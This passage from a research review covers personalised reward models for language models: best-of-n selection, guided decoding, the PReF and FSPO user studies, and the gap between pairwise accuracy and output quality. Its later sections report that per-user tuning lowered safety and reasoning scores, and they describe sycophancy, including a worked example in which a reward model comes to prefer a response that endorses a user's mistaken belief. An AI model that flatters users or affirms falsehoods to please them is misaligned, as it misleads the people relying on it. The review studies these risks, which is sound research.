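| Fine-tuning for each user | A set of language-model parameters | None, but each user needs a training run |
| One fine-tuned model for all users | Weights or examples | Processing the weights or examples |

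Storing 32 weights for each of a million users would take about 128 megabytes. If fine-tuning instead produced 10 million extra parameters per user, storing them would take about 20 terabytes.

For a 200-token response, best-of-40 generates 8,000 tokens and scores 40 texts, while guided decoding with ten candidates per step generates 200 tokens and scores 2,000 candidates. Rezk and colleagues reject best-of-n as too slow for personalised text. Even if a developer generates the responses in parallel, the user sees nothing until the reward model has compared the finished texts.

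### Choosing the best of 40 responses

Barreto and colleagues also tested best-of-n in their 13-property simulation. Two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, each wrote 20 responses to every prompt in UltraFeedback's test set. A fixed reward model and a reward-feature model adapted with 30 comparisons then each picked a response for each of 500 new users. The researchers recorded which of the two picks the user's formula scored higher, or a draw.

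The adapted model consistently beat the fixed one, and its share of wins grew with the number of candidates, up to 40. This is encouraging because the candidates came from different language models than the training data did, and a reward model can make new mistakes on unfamiliar text. But some of the growth is automatic. With only one candidate, both reward models have to pick it, so every comparison is a draw, and with two they still often pick the same one.

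### Two studies in which people chose the personalised response

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteer graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, though their breakdown of the results covers only 25. Each volunteer made 30 comparisons without knowing that the first 15 were for fitting the weights and the last 15 were the test. In the test, the volunteers preferred PReF's response to a standard GPT-4o response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

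The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they had it revise its standard response in many ways, such as making it more formal or more humorous. PReF then picked the revision that best fitted the volunteer's weights. The winning response had therefore gone through an extra round of revision and selection. A fixed reward model choosing from the same revisions might also have beaten the standard response, but the study didn't include one.

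Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, fine-tuned a single language model with three billion parameters to take a user's comparisons as input and write a response for that user. FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimisation. It has no separate reward model. Instead, it treats a response's reward as

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x, user's comparisons) / π₀(y | x, user's comparisons)]

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the model at the start. Training adjusts π so that this implicit reward is higher for the response each user preferred. The training data consisted of more than a million comparisons by simulated users. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to write the response.

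Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, spread evenly across genders and continents. On 11 questions, participants preferred FSPO's responses to the original language model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied responses from the same dataset 72% of the time. The researchers used requests for recommendations, such as travel advice, and left out questions about values. The result is good evidence about everyday tastes, but it doesn't cover the disagreements over religion or politics that many people in PRISM had.

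It is also unclear how much of FSPO's advantage comes from adapting to the person. In a test with simulated users, FSPO won 82.6% of the time against the original model. Another version won 72.4%, apparently without seeing the user's comparisons, though the results table identifies it only by its training method. If it didn't see them, general training accounts for 22 of the 33 percentage points above an even split. The human study had no such control. A simple one would be to give FSPO another participant's comparisons and measure how far its win rate falls.

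### When people see no improvement

Zhang, Liu and August (2026) got a less favourable result in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. They took conversations from 50 real chatbot users and extracted facts about each user, such as a job or a preferred format. Human annotators marked which facts were relevant to a new prompt. Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote responses with and without these facts.

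The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be no better than the generic ones. Even the best two models scored only slightly above neutral, and personalisation made the responses of two open models worse. Language models acting as judges gave higher ratings than people did, and several of the open ones rated responses higher when they explicitly mentioned a fact about the user. This is a reason for caution about the many experiments that use a language model to pick the winner.

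The researchers also trained reward models to predict the human ratings. The predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. But the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at just 0.325, so there may have been little agreement for the models to learn.

These annotators were also judging for someone else, whereas participants in the PReF and FSPO studies judged responses written for them. A third party may not recognise a response that suits the user perfectly. The reward models were also trained on combined ratings, so the low correlation isn't evidence about reward models adapted to individuals. Zhang and colleagues suggest user-specific reward models as a next step.

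### Accurate reward models can be poor guides

Most papers on adaptive reward models report pairwise accuracy and assume that higher accuracy leads to better responses. Rezk and colleagues tested this assumption for guided decoding. They defined policy accuracy as the share of comparisons in which the guided-decoding score, summed over the whole response, is higher for the response the user preferred.

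To test whether methods that score higher on one kind of accuracy also score higher on the other, they used Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two measures put a pair of methods in the same order. It is 1 if the order is always the same, 0 if it is the same half the time and −1 if it is never the same. On Reddit TL;DR, tau was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model, which means 54% to 66% of pairs were in the same order. On PRISM, it was between 0.17 and 0.29.

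The table gives results for Reddit TL;DR with the largest language model tested on it, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | Policy accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| A small separate network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Fixed reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF (modified) | 65.3% | 49.7% |
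| Language model without a reward model | – | 64.6% |

LoRe was the only method that ranked summaries better than the language model did on its own. The separate networks were correct on 77% of whole summaries, but only 55% once their rewards were part of the guided-decoding score.

One likely cause is that these reward models were trained on complete responses, but guided decoding uses them to score unfinished ones. An opening such as "There are two sides to this" could lead to a response that the user likes or dislikes. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, but they also tested GenARM, a non-personalised method designed to reward individual tokens, and it had similar problems.

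The definition of policy accuracy may also disadvantage the reward models. The score for the language model alone is an average over tokens, while the guided score is a sum. Each token's log probability is negative, so a sum tends to penalise longer responses. Some of the gap between guided and unguided scores could therefore come from response length.

The values of tau are also imprecise. Only eight methods have both scores on Reddit TL;DR, and if the two scores were unrelated, chance alone would typically move tau about 0.3 away from zero. The results rule out a very close relationship between the two kinds of accuracy but not a moderate one. The PRISM values are uncertain too, because they come from the 139-comparison test described earlier.

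### Comparing the output with what users wrote

A scoring rule can rank existing responses correctly and still lead to bad new ones. Rezk and colleagues therefore built Pref-LaMP, a dataset of abstracts and titles written by researchers. Each method adapts to a researcher's past titles and then generates a title for a new abstract. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the generated title shares with the one the researcher wrote. If both titles have ten words and five are the same, the score is 50.

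These are the results for a language model with seven billion parameters:

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No personalisation | – | 45.5 |
| Fixed reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, with a different training schedule | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| PReF (modified) | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Variational preference learning | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Random past examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
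| Retrieved past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The fixed reward model and LoRe were 19 points apart in pairwise accuracy, but their titles scored the same. At all four sizes of language model, the scores for the fixed model, LoRe and an averaged version of the separate networks were within 0.05 points of one another. This suggests that their rewards were usually too small to change which token ranked highest, as in the "Unfortunately" example with λ = 0.5. If so, the test is weak evidence of which of them had learned more about the user. When the rewards clearly changed the titles, as with variational preference learning, the titles mostly got worse.

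The comparisons in Pref-LaMP also have little to do with personal taste. Each one compares a researcher's title with the title of a paper on a similar topic. A reader who knew nothing about the researcher could often tell which title fitted the abstract, as the fixed model's 85% accuracy suggests. A method could therefore gain a lot of pairwise accuracy without learning anything about how the researcher writes.

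Rezk and colleagues also showed that evaluating a method with its own reward model is misleading. The fixed model scored its guided titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although guidance had raised ROUGE-1 by only half a point. GenARM scored its guided titles higher 99.8% of the time, although they matched the real titles slightly less closely than the unguided ones did.

### Examples in the prompt

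The best results on Pref-LaMP came from a method without a reward model. It retrieves eight of the researcher's past examples that are relevant to the new abstract and puts them in the prompt. Its advantage depended on the size of the language model:

| Language model | Best reward-guided score | Retrieved examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.5 | 44.0 |
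| 3 billion | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 46.0 | 48.9 |

Larger language models make better use of examples, so the gap might be wider with today's leading models, which are far bigger than any in this test. Rezk and colleagues recommend using retrieved examples for models with at least three billion parameters.

That advice may not apply outside tasks like this one. The examples contain titles that the researcher wrote, so they show the model what kind of text to produce, whereas a chatbot user's comparisons contain only text by other authors. In several tests described earlier, putting comparisons in the prompt barely helped a language model predict a user's choices, or made its predictions worse. Retrieval also finds papers on related topics, whose titles probably share technical terms with the right answer. That raises ROUGE-1 even if the model has learned nothing about the researcher's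 style.

PReF also did better than another form of prompting in a test by Shenfeld and colleagues. Participants in PRISM had written instructions for how they wanted an AI to behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's won 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. However, language models playing the participants picked the winners.

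Rezk and colleagues tested only guided decoding, which is the biggest gap in their work. Best-of-n uses a reward model to compare finished responses, which is what it was trained to do. The tests by Barreto and colleagues and the human study of PReF both used selection from finished responses, and both found a benefit. So the poor results of Rezk and colleagues may come more from guided decoding than from personal reward models in general. Researchers could test this by having real users judge best-of-n responses picked by reward models of different accuracy.

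### Lower scores on safety and reasoning

Adapting a reward model to one person can also make it worse at judgments it could already make. Dong and colleagues took a reward model optimised for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned a separate copy on each user's choices. They tested the copies on RewardBench, a set of comparisons in which one response is better by a general standard, for example because it refuses a dangerous request or solves a problem correctly. Scores on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%.

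The losses occurred with PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, the two simulated datasets. On Reddit TL;DR, accuracy on the users' choices and scores on RewardBench both stayed about the same, so further training on a narrow task doesn't seem enough to cause the losses. More plausibly, the simulated users' choices pulled the model away from general standards. For instance, some P-SOUPS users want unfriendly answers, and their comparisons don't reward the model for staying accurate or safe.

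This experiment measured reward models, so it doesn't show that an assistant would give 20% more dangerous or incorrect responses. It also fine-tuned the whole model, which is the most invasive form of adaptation because it can overwrite any parameter. Methods that freeze the reward features can't erase a feature that tracks safety, but they may give it too little weight.

Barreto and colleagues argue that best-of-n has a safeguard, because the reward model can only choose among responses that the language model generated. If those are all accurate and ethical, personalisation mainly affects matters of taste. But generating more responses makes it more likely that at least one is a rare failure. If 1% of responses contain a falsehood that the user would like to hear, there is a 33% chance that at least one of 40 does, and a badly adapted reward model may pick it.

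### Flattery

A personal reward model could learn to reward agreement with the user. Suppose it scores responses on accuracy and agreement, with weights of 3 and 1, and the user states a mistaken belief. A response that corrects the belief scores 1 on accuracy and −1 on agreement, for a reward of 2. A response that goes along with it scores 0 on accuracy and 1 on agreement, for a reward of 1. If the user's past choices raise the weight on agreement to 2, the rewards become 1 and 2, so the flattering response now gets the higher reward.

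*OP-Bench* (2026) separates three kinds of sycophancy: agreeing with false statements, exaggerating agreement with a user's values, and confirming memories that the assistant doesn't have. The distinction matters because giving a religious user a religious answer isn't flattery in the way that endorsing a factual error is.

The available evidence comes from assistants given a profile or memory of the user, not from reward models fitted to comparisons. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in most models tested, but not in Llama 4 Scout. In GPT 5.1, context about the user didn't increase sycophancy.

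The effects of personalisation also depend on the assistant's role. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine leading models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Personalisation generally made the models more emotionally validating and deferential. It also made them more likely to challenge the user's assumptions when giving advice, but more likely to give up their position under pressure from the user when acting as a social peer.

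The content of a profile may matter less than one would expect. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), most sycophantic answers appeared with most of the profiles tested, and only 5.5% were specific to a few. Any profile may encourage agreement, or some questions may lead to it regardless of who asks. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a way to separate these explanations by asking the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile and with a very different person's. The same design would work for personal reward models, with another user's weights replacing the other person's profile.

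### Narrower views and loss of privacy

Barreto and colleagues warn that personalisation could reinforce people's existing opinions and increase polarisation, as do Dong and colleagues, but neither team measured this. The human studies can't show whether it happens, because PReF adapted to traits such as length and humour, FSPO avoided questions about values, and both studies were too short to detect a change in anyone's opinions. Barreto and colleagues also see a possible benefit for public debate, because assistants could express minority views that a fixed reward model would leave out.

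A personal reward model also creates a privacy risk, because a user's weights could identify them. In principle, 33 choices between two responses would be enough to tell apart everyone on Earth, if each choice split the population evenly and the choices were unrelated. Real choices are related, so it would take more. The weights could also reveal sensitive information, for example if one feature tracked religious content. Fitting the weights on the user's own device would keep the comparisons private, but the reward model would still need the weights, wherever it runs.

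Written profiles can also be wrong. In the study by Zhang, Liu and August, language models drew conclusions about users that annotators often rejected or doubted. One such conclusion was that a user was learning French, based on a single request for a translation.

### What should users be allowed to change?

In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024), Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale ask how far personalisation should go and who should decide. In an earlier version of their work, they proposed three tiers: governments would set limits for everyone, companies could add their own, and users could adjust the model's behaviour within both.

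Best-of-n makes such limits fairly easy to apply. A fixed safety model can first remove unacceptable responses, and the personal reward model then chooses among the rest, so no set of user weights can bring back a removed response. With guided decoding or fine-tuning, a developer would have to check the finished text and generate a new response if it failed.

Deciding what the first step should remove is harder. Barreto and colleagues suggest guidelines for data collection that distinguish real disagreement on subjective matters from denying facts or departing from prevailing ethical norms. Facts are often a workable boundary, but prevailing norms are riskier because the majority largely determines them. A small religious group's teaching on marriage could count as a legitimate difference in values or as a departure from the norm. If it counted as a departure, the filter would remove the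 responses that the group's members asked for.
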